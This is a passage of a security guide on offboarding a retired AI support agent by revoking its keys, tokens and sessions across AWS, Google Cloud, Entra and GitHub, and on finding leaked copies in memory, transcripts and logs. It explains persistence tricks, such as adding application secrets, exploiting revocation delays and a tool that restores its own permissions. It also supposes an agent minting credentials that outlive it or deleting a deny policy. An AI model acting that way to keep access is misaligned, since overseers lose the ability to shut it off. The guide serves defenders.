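The administrator now has a list of the support agent's five credentials and one pending job. Deleting the API key first would remove a credential that never expires and gives access to a whole account, but it would leave the refresh token working. Suppose the reporting team deletes the key at 10:05, and the administrator then spends 25 minutes helping to repair the script that shared it. Anyone who holds the refresh token could still obtain an access token at 10:29 and keep reading customer records until 11:29. MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how a refresh token can be used to obtain new access tokens without prompting the user.

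Deleting the agent's API key does not stop its refresh token from being used to get new access tokens, because the refresh token belongs to a different issuer. It is safer to start by revoking whatever can create new credentials, so that the list of credentials to cancel stops growing while the administrator works through it.

### The order for the support agent

| Time | Step | What the administrator does |
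|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Preserve evidence | Exports the credential list, consent grants and logs |
| 10:03 | Close every path that can mint credentials | Has the login system refuse the agent and its sub-agent, and confirms that the old cloud key is gone |
| 10:06 | Deny existing sessions at the upstream services | Adds a deny policy for the cloud session, and asks the customer-records and order-history teams to block both agents by name |
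| 10:10 | Delete keys | Has the reporting team cancel the API key |
| 10:15 | Revoke refresh tokens and consents | Revokes the refresh token and removes the manager's consent grant |
| 10:20 | Cancel queued work | Has the mail service delete the 10:30 job |
| Before that night | Replace shared secrets | Has the reporting team give its script a new key |

The team should export the logs and credential records before deleting any credentials, because deleting a credential can also delete the record of who created it and when it was last used. The export need not take long, and if somebody is currently misusing the agent's access, one person can shut off the ways to issue new credentials while another copies the logs. The team should avoid discussing the work in any mailbox or chat channel that the agent can read.

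A refresh token is only one way to get new credentials. A cloud key can open sessions, a client secret can obtain access tokens, and an agent with administrative permissions may be able to create new keys. The sub-agent could also exchange its token for another one, so the login system has to block both agents. Blocking an agent is quick and easy to undo. The refresh token still exists, but the login system won't accept it. If the login system cannot block a single program, the administrator should revoke the refresh token at this step rather than at 10:15.

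The next two steps, adding a deny rule and deleting keys, deal with credentials that already work. A deny rule can cover many sessions at once, and the administrator can remove it if it blocks the wrong program. Deleting a key is usually permanent and can break something else, so the "other users" row of the list is worth checking again first. With enough people, a team can do both steps at the same time. It matters most that the team closes the minting paths before either step, because the deny rule doesn't cover sessions opened after its cutoff time.

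By 10:15 nobody can use the refresh token, but it would work again if someone later unblocked the agent's registration, perhaps to reuse it for a test. Revoking the token removes that risk. The consent grant has to be revoked too, because an issuer may treat it as standing approval and give the agent new tokens without asking the manager again.

The administrator cancels queued jobs after this, because an agent that still had access could submit them again. But a job that is due to start soon may have to be cancelled first. If the mail service had been scheduled to send the 400 messages at 10:05, someone would have needed to delete that job before revoking the agent's access. Some services also let only a job's creator cancel it, and by this point the agent's token no longer works. The administrator then needs help from someone who runs the mail service, so the list of pending work includes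 that person's name.

The reporting script runs only at night, so the reporting team can cancel the shared API key in the morning and install a new one by the evening. For a program that runs all day, the team would have to create a second key, move the program to it and then cancel the first. The retired agent's copy would keep working until that last step. Some providers also limit how many keys a user can have. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page for Amazon's permissions system, explains that a user who already has the maximum number of access keys must delete one before creating another. A team in that position has to accept a short outage or move the program to a different user.

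### What cancelling ends at AWS

Deleting an AWS access key stops requests signed with it and prevents it from opening new sessions. The sessions it has already opened continue, so the administrator has to deny those separately. This policy, with a made-up date, denies every session that began before 10:06:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
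    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T10:06:00Z"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `Action` and `Resource` lines cover everything the session could do. For each request, AWS compares the time in the last line with the time it issued the session's credentials. The support agent's session began at 09:30, so AWS refuses its requests. AWS would still accept requests from a session opened at 10:07, and requests signed directly with a long-term key, because those have no session time to compare. Both steps are therefore needed, since deleting the key stops its further use but doesn't end sessions that are already open, which the deny policy blocks.

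Many companies let people and programs into AWS through the company's own identity provider. Removing an account there doesn't immediately end its access to AWS. According to Red Canary, a security company, AWS checks for the removal only when the user asks for a new token, which can leave a long gap. Red Canary recommends deny policies. To aim one at a single user, the administrator finds that user's ID in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, and writes it into the policy's condition. The need for this ID is another reason to save the logs first. Red Canary describes the effect on a role as immediate, but AWS warns that changes to roles and policies may not be visible everywhere at once.

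### What cancelling ends at Google Cloud, Entra and GitHub

On Google Cloud, programs usually sign in through a service account, which can have several keys. Deleting a key stops anyone from using it to obtain new tokens, but it does not revoke the short-lived tokens already obtained with it. Disabling the service account stops those tokens from working, but it also cuts off every other program that uses the account. Some users may have permission to impersonate the service account, which lets them create tokens for it without a key. An administrator who deletes the keys but leaves the account enabled should remove that permission as well.

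In Microsoft Entra, the right action depends on how the agent signs in. An agent that acts for an employee holds refresh tokens under the employee's account. CISA gives commands that revoke these tokens for every user in the organisation and warns that people will have to sign in again. To retire one agent, an administrator would run the command for only the employee's account, but the employee would still have to sign in again in other applications. Access tokens already issued keep working until they expire, unless the service supports continuous access evaluation and refuses them sooner. Removing a consent grant also prevents new tokens but leaves existing ones valid.

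An agent that signs in as itself has no employee session to revoke. Disabling the agent's own identity is the better way to stop it from getting new tokens, because other agents may depend on the same blueprint secrets. If somebody has copied a blueprint secret, the team has to replace it for all of the blueprint's agents.

Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once, according to its *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*. Administrators can now limit an action to one type, such as personal access tokens (strings that stand in for a user's password), SSH keys or tokens issued to an OAuth application. They can apply it to a whole enterprise, an organisation within it or one user. GitHub records each action in an audit log and emails the affected users.

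On GitHub, deauthorising a credential withdraws its approval under the company's single sign-on, which protects the company's resources but leaves the credential in existence. Revoking or deleting the credential ends it. Both actions, when done in bulk, work by credential type, so if an employee has three personal access tokens and the agent uses one of them, a bulk revocation removes all three. The bulk actions also cover only credentials that belong to users. An agent may have a deploy key, which belongs to a repository, or a token issued to an installed GitHub App, and the administrator has to withdraw those separately.

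| Provider | Action | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Delete an access key | Requests signed with the key, and new sessions opened with it | Sessions already open |
| AWS | Deny sessions issued before a set time | All requests from those sessions | Later sessions, and long-term keys |
| AWS | Remove the user at the company's identity provider | New AWS tokens for that user | AWS tokens already issued |
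| Google Cloud | Delete a service account key | New tokens obtained with that key | Tokens already issued, and the account's other keys |
| Google Cloud | Disable the service account | The account's keys and tokens | The keys themselves, which work again if someone re-enables the account |
| Entra | Revoke a user's refresh tokens | New access tokens, until the user signs in again | Access tokens already issued, and application secrets |
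| Entra | Remove a consent grant | New tokens under that grant | Access tokens already issued |
| Entra | Disable an agent's identity | New tokens for that agent | The blueprint's secrets, and any token that a service checks only locally |
| GitHub | Deauthorise one type of credential | Use of those credentials under single sign-on | The credentials themselves |
| GitHub | Revoke one type of credential | Those users' credentials of that type | Other types, deploy keys and app installation tokens |

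### A stolen refresh token can become an application secret

Revoking a user's refresh tokens leaves application secrets in place, and a CISA exercise showed how an intruder could use this. CISA's red team, which attacks organisations with their permission to test their defences, ran two simultaneous assessments and published the results on August 25, 2026. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the team's attack on the first organisation, a government services body.

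The team found an application in Entra that had permission to read and write Outlook mail. It then moved to the computer of the application's owner and stole the owner's primary refresh token, which Windows uses to sign the user in to many services. The team used this token to add a new secret to the application, which let the team sign in as the application and read the organisation's mail, including messages between the security staff. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the team used the mail to check whether the defenders had noticed anything, and they had not.

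Wes (2026) writes in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, a post on a security company's blog, that the new secret survived the organisation's response. According to the other accounts, nobody there responded, so the exercise did not test this. The secret probably would have survived a response, though, because it belonged to the application and revoking the owner's refresh token would not have removed it.

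At the second organisation, a water utility, the team found a disabled account that still owned an application with access to every employee's mail. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team re-enabled the account, obtained its credentials and added a secret to the application. The utility's defenders were much better than the first organisation's and isolated the first infected computers within 20 minutes. However, neither organisation had a mature procedure for revoking stolen tokens, so the team kept its access to the cloud after defenders had removed its access elsewhere, according to *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (Expert Insights, 2026).

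The red team had taken over both networks before it reached these applications, and neither case involved an AI agent. But an agent that can manage applications, or that works through the account of someone who can, can use the same method to create a credential that outlasts it. When the administrator closes the minting paths, they should look up every application the agent's account owns, transfer it to someone else, and then check the creation date of each of its secrets. This check has to come after the refresh token stops working, or somebody could add another secret after the check.

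CISA recommends that organisations write and rehearse a procedure for revoking tokens. It also recommends applying Conditional Access to programs as well as people. IntelFusions reports that applying it to programs would have blocked the attack on the first organisation, and that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation do this.

### How attackers kept their access to Trivy

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes an attack on Trivy, the company's open-source security scanner, that began in late February 2026. Attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build system and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and rotated its credentials, replacing old ones with new ones. Aqua later concluded that the rotation was incomplete and that the attacker still had access because some of the credentials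 available to them remained valid.

The attacker returned on March 19, 18 days after the rotation. They used `aqua-bot`, a service account that automated the project's releases, to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool, so companies already using those versions would run the attacker's code. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then ran the normal scan so that users would see the output they expected. The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours.

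On March 22 the attacker returned, published two more malicious packages, and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua noticed this as an outside firm it had already hired was starting work on the response. Aqua reported that it had locked down all automated actions, service accounts and tokens across its open-source organisation, and had found no sign of harm to its commercial products.

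The investigation does not identify which credential the first rotation missed. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, a security company's entry on the incident, offers a more specific possible explanation. The rotation took a few days, and the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets as they arrived. Aqua does not confirm this. Its admission is still strong evidence that the rotation was incomplete, because the company had good reason to prefer a different explanation.

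The possibility that Mondoo describes is the main reason to replace shared secrets last. Suppose the support agent could read the folder that holds the reporting script's settings. If the reporting team put the new API key there at 10:05, while the agent's cloud session still worked, the agent could copy the new key as easily as the old one. By the evening the session no longer works, and the team can install the new key safely. If the team isn't sure that the agent has lost access to the folder, it should store the new key somewhere the agent never had access to.

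### Replacing the issuer's signing key

An organisation that runs its own login system can also cancel self-contained tokens by replacing the key used to sign them. It creates a new key pair, signs new tokens with the new private key and removes the old public key from its published list. Once a service drops its copy of the old public key, it rejects every token signed with the old private key, even those that have not expired.

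This method cancels even tokens that nobody listed, so it is useful when an administrator doesn't trust the list. But it cannot single out one agent. If the login team replaced the key at 10:10 and the customer-records service updated its copy at 10:30, the support agent's access token would stop working 20 minutes early. So would the tokens of every other agent and employee who used the same login system. Most of their programs would recover by using refresh tokens, but some would fail until a person signed in again. A service that was slow to fetch the new key might also reject valid new tokens for a while.

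The support agent's refresh token would probably keep working after the signing key was replaced. Refresh tokens are often random strings that the issuer looks up in its own database, and a new signing key doesn't change that database. Unless the administrator had already blocked the agent or revoked the refresh token, the agent could exchange it at 10:31 for an access token signed with the new key. The API key and the cloud session would also keep working because they come from other issuers.

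Services may also take a long time to stop accepting the old key. Wes warns that a custom application can keep trusting an old signing certificate from its local cache, so an emergency replacement requires a list of the services that check tokens and a way to make each one reload its keys. In a routine replacement, the issuer leaves the old public key on its list of keys until the last token signed with it has expired, so nobody loses access early.

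For a single retired agent with an hour-long token, the disruption is rarely worth it. It is much easier to justify when somebody has stolen the signing key, because the thief can forge tokens in anyone's name. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that the two agencies' guidance was final. According to Wes, the guidance cites foreign attackers who forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency.

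Some companies use Microsoft's AD FS software to sign their employees in to Microsoft 365. CISA tells these companies to respond to an incident by issuing new AD FS certificates before they revoke refresh tokens. If they revoked the tokens first, someone with the old signing key could forge another sign-in and get a new refresh token.

### Asking an issuer to revoke everything at once

An administrator has few standard ways to cancel all of one user's tokens. The existing OAuth revocation standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires the token itself, so it doesn't help an administrator who knows which agent to cut off but doesn't have its tokens.

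*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that names the user instead. A company's identity provider or a security tool sends the issuer an identifier, such as an email address, and proves it has permission to make the request. The issuer must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but this is optional because some issuers cannot cancel self-contained tokens.

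If the issuer accepts the request, it replies with the code 204. Parecki states that this reply means the revocation has begun, and that some tokens may still work at that point. Issuers that store tokens on many servers may need longer to finish. An issuer can send a second message once it has revoked all the tokens and begun to require a new sign-in, but the proposal does not require this message. A security tool that treats the 204 as proof of revocation could close an incident while the tokens still work.

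The request is a poor fit for some agents. If the support agent worked through a manager's account, revoking everything under the manager's name would sign the manager out on every device. Parecki notes that someone could abuse the request to lock people out, and advises issuers to limit which users each caller can name. The rules are also written for users, so an agent that signs in with its own key may fall outside them.

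The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Parecki submitted it as an individual, and the latest version expired in August 2026. An administrator therefore has to ask each issuer whether it offers anything similar and what its success reply means. If the support agent's login system returned a 204 at 10:15, the accurate entry in the offboarding record would be "accepted at 10:15", with the completion time left blank.

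## Allowing for the delay before a deleted key stops working

At 10:10 the reporting team cancels the support agent's API key, and the outside service's console stops listing it. The service may keep accepting the key for a few seconds or many minutes. An API key has no expiry time to cap the revocation window, so the window equals the propagation delay plus any caching time (P + C in the earlier calculation), and someone testing from outside the service can measure only that total.

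### How one key can be both accepted and refused

A large provider checks keys on many servers. Each server uses its own copy of the key records, so it can answer quickly and keep running when other servers fail. When somebody deletes a key, the provider immediately records the deletion in one place, then updates the copies. Engineers call this design eventual consistency because the copies eventually agree but can differ in the meantime.

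Suppose three servers check the support agent's key, and the deletion reaches them at 10:10:05, 10:16 and 10:31. At 10:12 the first server refuses the key and the other two accept it. A caller usually can't choose the server, so someone who keeps trying gets a mixture of refusals and successes until 10:31. One refusal at 10:12 is therefore little evidence that the other servers have stopped accepting the key.

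The console doesn't show this delay, because it reads the record that changes first. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* divides Amazon's permissions system into a "control plane", where administrators create and delete resources, and a "data plane", which checks whether to allow requests. The control plane shows each change immediately, but the data plane can lag by "several seconds or longer". AWS chose this design for speed and reliability. Its identity system handled a couple of thousand permission checks a second in 2011 and more than half a billion calls a second by 2023.

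### Google API keys

Leon, who works for the security software company Aikido, measured the delay for Google's standard API keys in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Programs use these keys to call services such as Maps, the BigQuery database and the Gemini models. Leon's study was published on May 21, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes, research shows* (2026).

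Leon ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. In each trial, Leon created a key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Leon chose this rate to reach as many of Google's servers as possible without burdening them. The deleted keys kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Spot checks a few weeks later showed the same behaviour, so a temporary network fault is an unlikely explanation.

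Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. An administrator who tested the key during the second trial would probably have seen it refused and assumed it had stopped working.

In a follow-up test, Leon set up one Google Cloud machine each in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In each of five trials, Leon deleted one key and sent requests from all three machines in parallel. In the first minute of the first trial, 82% of requests from the US machine succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% each for the US and Europe and 22% for Asia. Leon could not explain the difference, because Google may route a request from Singapore to a server elsewhere. An administrator's test from one office doesn't show how often a deleted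 key would still work from another continent.

Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner. A newer type of Gemini key took about one minute, and a service account key took about five seconds. Standard keys for Maps and BigQuery took about as long as standard Gemini keys, so the delay seems to depend on the type of credential rather than the service.

Ten trials are too few to establish the maximum delay, and Leon notes that a higher request rate might have found a longer one. Leon saw only which requests succeeded, so the cause of the delay inside Google's systems is unknown. Aikido benefits from alarming findings, but anyone with a Google account can repeat the test on their own key, and Google's reply, as Leon describes it, accepted that the delay exists.

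### Google's response

Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google to regard the delay as a known property of the system, not a security issue. Bitdefender, relaying Aikido's account, adds that Google considered the behaviour intended and a fix infeasible. Help Net Security's news report on the study, *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, also said that Google did not intend to fix the delay. Google does not appear to have announced a fix since.

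Leon accepts that a delay is harmless for most cloud services but finds it hard to justify for authentication, and cites the two faster credential types as evidence that Google could do better. This is a good argument, but outsiders can't tell how hard the fix would be, because the systems behind standard keys may be older or more heavily cached than those behind service accounts. The console's wording is harder to defend. When a user deletes a key, Google's message says that it "can no longer be used to make API requests", which was false for at least several minutes in Leon's tests.

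Google has been moving Gemini users to a different kind of key, called an authorisation key, which is tied to a service account. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide by the security vendor Abbi Labs, says that AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, began creating new keys this way on May 28, 2026. Leon found that deleted keys with the prefix `AQ.` stop working in about a minute, and these appear to be authorisation keys. When Steve asked for an old-style key on Google's developer forum, in *Account restricted to AQ. keys after accidental exposure*, the reply was that AI Studio would now create only `AQ` keys.

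Google also planned for the Gemini service to reject all standard keys from September 2026. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on November 29, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted standard keys, so it is unclear whether the full cut-off went ahead. The change would not help with Maps or BigQuery, so anyone who retires an agent with a standard key for either should still plan for the long delay.

### Delays at other providers

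Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* measured a delay of about four seconds between a change to an AWS identity's keys or permissions and its enforcement. Kabinet's blog post *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* reports a result consistent with this and adds rough timings for three other clouds. Kabinet disabled accounts or attached deny policies instead of deleting keys. Kabinet's timings come from one person's informal tests, and the post warns that network delays make them inexact.

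The last column shows how many calls an agent could attempt in that time at two calls a second.

| Provider | Change | Delay | Tester | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Deny policy or key change | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae | 8 |
| Google | Service account key deleted | About 5 seconds | Leon | 10 |
| Google | Service account disabled | About 5 seconds | Kabinet | 10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Deny policy attached | About 7 seconds | Kabinet | 14 |
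| Microsoft Entra | User account disabled | 9 and 14 seconds in two runs | Kabinet | 18 to 28 |
| Google | Newer Gemini key deleted | About 1 minute | Leon | 120 |
| Google | Standard API key deleted | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon | 960 to 2,760 |

Only some of these attempts would succeed. At the first-minute rates Leon saw for standard keys, between 6 and 95 of the first 120 calls would get through. If 49% of calls succeeded over a full 23 minutes, as they did from the US and European machines, the agent would complete about 1,350 of its 2,760 calls. At the Asian rate of 22%, it would complete about 600. Even 600 calls would be plenty for copying files. Leon points out that a key with access to Gemini can retrieve users' uploaded documents and cached conversations.

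The Entra figures apply only where continuous access evaluation is working. Elsewhere the user's token lasts until it expires.

Restoring access can be slow too. When Kabinet switched the disabled Entra account back on, its commands kept failing for a while, and Microsoft warns of a delay of up to 15 minutes in its documentation. An administrator who disables the wrong agent may therefore not be able to fix the mistake immediately.

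### Why a few seconds can matter

For the support agent, four extra seconds at AWS would mean about eight more reads or writes of support files. The delay is much more serious when a credential can create other credentials or change permissions. One successful call could create a new key that outlasts the old one. The agent's account might also be able to remove a deny policy before it takes effect, because the control plane shows the policy immediately but the data plane takes longer to enforce it. Even without an attacker, an agent with permission to repair its own deployment might treat the new policy as a fault and delete it.

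Agavriloae reported the problem to AWS, which then stopped deleted keys from creating new ones. Agavriloae wrote that AWS had not yet fixed the other cases.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes a second set of tests. Its tester worked with Agavriloae on a tool that security teams can practice against, which holds administrator permissions and automatically restores them when someone removes them. The tester tried to stop the tool from inside the AWS account by attaching deny policies, capping its permissions, deactivating its key, deleting its role and running AWS's own automated containment procedures, but all of these failed. Scripts that acted faster than the tool sometimes worked, but they exploited that tool's timing and might not stop another.

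A service control policy did stop it. An organisation sets this rule above its individual AWS accounts, so even an administrator in one of those accounts can't remove it. Sonrai Security's own product also passed, but it uses the same kind of policy, and the company has an interest in recommending it. Agavriloae advises applying such a policy first, then deleting keys and ending sessions as usual.

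According to Sonrai Security, service control policies are available only for accounts in an AWS organisation, and they don't restrict identities in the organisation's management account. That is a good reason to keep agents out of that account. Agavriloae describes the policies' effect as immediate, but neither test reports a timing. After applying a policy, the administrator should search the activity log for any user, role or key created in the minutes around the command, because a policy that names only the agent would not cover an identity the agent had just created.

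The support agent can read and write files but can't change permissions, so the ordinary deny policy is enough. If a provider has no equivalent of a service control policy, the upstream service or a network firewall can block the agent, as long as the agent can't edit the settings of either.

### How long to wait

Leon recommends treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation, which allows a margin beyond the longest window in the tests. If the support agent's key were a standard Google key deleted at 10:10, the last successful call could come at about 10:33, and the team would assume that the key worked until 10:40. The wait would not delay the team here, because the sub-agent's token lasts until 10:55 anyway.

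A five-minute wait leaves a generous margin for the changes that took effect within 14 seconds, but it is only a rule of thumb because AWS gives no maximum. AWS tells customers to verify that a change has spread before production systems depend on it. If nobody has measured the delay for a service, a team can delete a spare key and time how long it keeps working, preferably before the team has an agent to retire. The wait starts at the last deletion, so a team that deletes three keys at 10:10, 10:20 and 10:35 should count from 10:35. All of these waits assume that the deletion reaches every server, and waiting longer won't help if the message is lost.

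During the wait, the team should leave the agent marked as suspended and keep new secrets out of anywhere the old key gives access to. The team should also check who has permission to undo the deletion, because Google's console has a button for restoring deleted keys.

Google's checklist for a leaked key is to create a replacement, move the application to it and only then disable the old key, to avoid downtime. The checklist omits the deletion delay. If the move takes an hour, the leaked key could work for about an hour and a half after the team starts. If nothing else uses a retired agent's key, the team doesn't need a replacement and can delete the key straight away.

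The delay also affects brokers that create a key for each task and delete it afterwards. Leon notes that one that does this with standard Google keys would have to wait 23 minutes after each deletion to be sure the key had stopped working.

### What to watch during the wait

The most useful signal is a successful call made with the deleted key. In Google's console, the usage pages for each service show requests by credential. The support agent's key had one other user, a script that runs only at night, so a successful call at 10:20 would mean that someone or something else had a copy. The team couldn't speed up the deletion, but it could reduce the harm, for example by removing files that the key could read. Billing is also worth watching, since spending caps for higher-tier Gemini customers can reach $100,000 or more, according to Bitdefender.

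Restrictions set in advance also help. Google lets an owner limit a key to certain services and network addresses. If a key works only from the company's own network, an outsider can do little with it during those 23 minutes, though a program inside the network could still use it.

A team that checks only Google's usage figures for service accounts could see no activity while an authorisation key is still in use. Google warns that these figures leave out requests made with such keys, even though each key belongs to a service account.

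Refused calls are harder to interpret. Google's usage graph labels them `apikey:UNKNOWN`, and Leon found that the label covers requests using any of the project's deleted keys, including one deleted days earlier. Suppose the graph shows 40 refused calls at 11:00. They could come from a thief trying the support agent's key, or from a forgotten program still using a key deleted last spring. The graph doesn't show which key the caller used, so an investigator can't tell whether to look for an intruder or fix an old configuration file.

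A team can reduce this confusion by saving the graph before it deletes anything. If about 40 refused calls an hour were already arriving the day before, the retired agent's key probably isn't the cause. Deleting keys on different days also makes it easier to match a rise in refusals to a particular key, but the delay is safe only for keys that nobody is misusing. If the service logs the network address of each request, the team can compare those addresses with the ones of the machines where the agent used to run.

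## Finding copies in process memory, logs and files

A refused call from an unfamiliar address suggests that somebody outside the team has a copy of the support agent's API key. While an agent runs, copies of its secrets spread through the machine's memory, and some end up in logs and files that remain for months after the agent stops. An administrator can cancel a listed key without finding these copies, but the search is still necessary because it may turn up secrets that nobody listed.

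### Why the secret has to be readable

A service accepts a bearer secret only if the caller presents the whole string, so the calling program needs it in plaintext. Each time the support agent calls the outside service, its program adds a line like this one to the request:

```
Authorization: Bearer k7Qd-made-up-4471
```

The connection encrypts the request only after the program has written this line. A secret store can keep the key encrypted on disk, but it has to give the agent the plaintext. Some keys, such as AWS access keys, are never sent to the service. The program sends only a signature, but it still needs the plaintext key in memory to compute it.

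Suppose the team gives the agent its API key in an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. The program reads the variable into a string. A web library copies the string into the request header, and an encryption library copies the header into its own memory. After one request, the machine's memory holds at least four copies of the key.

Programs that the agent starts usually get a copy too, because a new process inherits its parent's environment variables unless somebody removes them. For example, a shell command that counts files also receives the API key. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a widely used coding agent, explains why it is unsafe to assume that the agent "cannot see" such secrets. Any command that prints the environment shows them to the model. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds that an agent's own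 safeguards do not observe what its child processes do.

Memory can also end up on disk in several ways:

- **Crash dumps.** When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file so that a developer can look for the fault. The developer may then attach the file to a bug report, which takes the key to machines with weaker protection.
- **Swap.** When memory runs short, the operating system moves some of it to disk. The key can stay there after the agent's process ends, until other data overwrites it.
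- **Machine snapshots.** A snapshot of a virtual machine can include its memory. Anyone who restores the snapshot next month starts the retired agent again in the middle of its task, with all its credentials loaded.

It can be hard to establish afterwards which of these copies an intruder used. Attackers used a Microsoft signing key to steal 60,000 government emails. In September 2023, Microsoft said that a crash dump from 2021 had carried the key out of a protected network into a debugging environment, which the attackers could reach through an engineer's account. In March 2024, it said that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft still believed that the key had left the protected network through operational errors, but the crash dump remains a hypothesis.

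### Why programs cannot reliably erase a string

Programs written in Python, Java or JavaScript cannot reliably wipe a key from memory after each request if the key is stored in an ordinary string, because they cannot change the string's characters. Assigning a new value to the variable leaves the old string in memory. The garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, eventually marks that space as free but does not necessarily clear it. Some collectors also move strings while the program runs and leave the old copies behind.

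In C, a programmer can overwrite the key directly, but the compiler may remove that instruction to save time because the program never reads the overwritten memory again. Special functions prevent this, but they clear only the copy the programmer knows about and leave those in the web and encryption libraries.

In 2004, Jim Chow and colleagues at Stanford simulated a whole computer and tracked passwords through ordinary programs, including a web browser and a web server. They found copies scattered through the memory of the programs and the operating system, and the programs did almost nothing to limit how long those copies lasted. In a follow-up published in 2005, they filled part of a computer's memory with recognisable data and could still find some of it two weeks later, even though people had been using the machine. Some operating systems can now clear memory as soon as a program releases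 it, but programs still make copies in much the same way.

Ending a retired agent's process is more useful than trying to wipe strings inside it. The operating system takes back the memory and clears each part before giving it to another program, so ordinary programs cannot read what the agent left there. Ending the process does not remove copies already written to disk.

### Copies in the agent's conversation and records

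Suppose the support agent's connection to the outside service fails, and a manager pastes the API key into the chat so the agent can try again. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where a pasted key can go next: conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Several of these systems are unsuitable for secrets because they are designed to keep information and make it easy to find.

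The key first enters the model's context, the text that the model reads before each step. The agent's software sends this text to the model at every step, so if another company runs the model, that company receives the key each time. According to *Data usage*, a policy page for Claude Code, Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days, though some large customers can arrange for it to keep none.

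The agent's software may also save the conversation on the local machine. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code writes everything that passes through a tool to a plaintext transcript, including file contents and command output. Only the operating system's file permissions protect these transcripts. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, but the cleanup is part of the program itself, so the transcripts will probably remain if nobody runs Claude Code on the machine after the agent retires.

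A key can reach a transcript without anyone pasting it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a session in which an agent listed the programs running on a machine to debug a problem. One program's command line contained an API key, which then became part of the transcript. The setup guides that GitGuardian criticised often recommend putting keys in command-line arguments too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user report that Claude displayed three credential files in full, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords.

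Many agents also have a long-term memory, which stores notes for later tasks. The support agent might save the key with the note "use this key if the connection fails". A replacement agent that inherits the memory would also inherit the key. Claude Code's automatic cleanup does not delete the agent's saved memories, so a key in one of them can outlast the transcript it came from.

When an agent uses a tool, the model writes the arguments for the call. If the model has seen the key, it may write the key into a command, which the tool-call log then records. The evidence the administrator exported at 10:00 may therefore contain working secrets, so the team should restrict access to it and include it in the search.

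Developers often send a trace of each task, with the inputs and outputs of every step, to a monitoring company. If a trace contains a key, the team has to ask that company to delete it. Error reports can also carry keys to another company. When a user sends feedback from Claude Code with the `/feedback` command, Anthropic receives the full conversation and keeps it for five years. If a user agrees to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Claude Code removes known types of key before uploading a survey transcript, but it would miss a key in an unfamiliar format.

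The last place to look is in connector configuration files, where GitGuardian found thousands of working secrets. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that connectors often keep plaintext credentials at predictable file paths, where malicious software can look for them. Other users of the same machine can also read the file if its permissions are too loose. Backup software may copy the file to cloud storage, in which case deleting the local file leaves the key in the backup.

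### How often researchers find secrets there

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add an ability to an agent. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a search of session logs from a security-testing agent that sends them to its developer by default. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post.

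| Source | Material searched | Result | How the researchers identified secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 skills from one marketplace | 520 skills exposed credentials | Code analysis, test runs with fake credentials, and human review |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 230,935 session logs | 1,059 logs had a credential in a prompt | Pattern matching, with a filter for made-up keys |
| *Agents in the Wild* | Posts and comments on Moltbook | 572 matches from 101 agents | Pattern matching |

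The study of skills gives the best idea of how the leaks happen. Chen and colleagues found the problem in 520 skills from a random tenth of the marketplace, which implies about 5,200 among all 170,226. They judged 83 of the 520 malicious and attributed the rest to careless developers. The careless skills had 1,371 faults, and 1,007 of them involved printing or logging a secret. Developers often print values while testing a program. In ordinary software the output may go no further than the developer's screen, but agent software passes it to the model. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, so anyone who got the output could have kept obtaining new access tokens.

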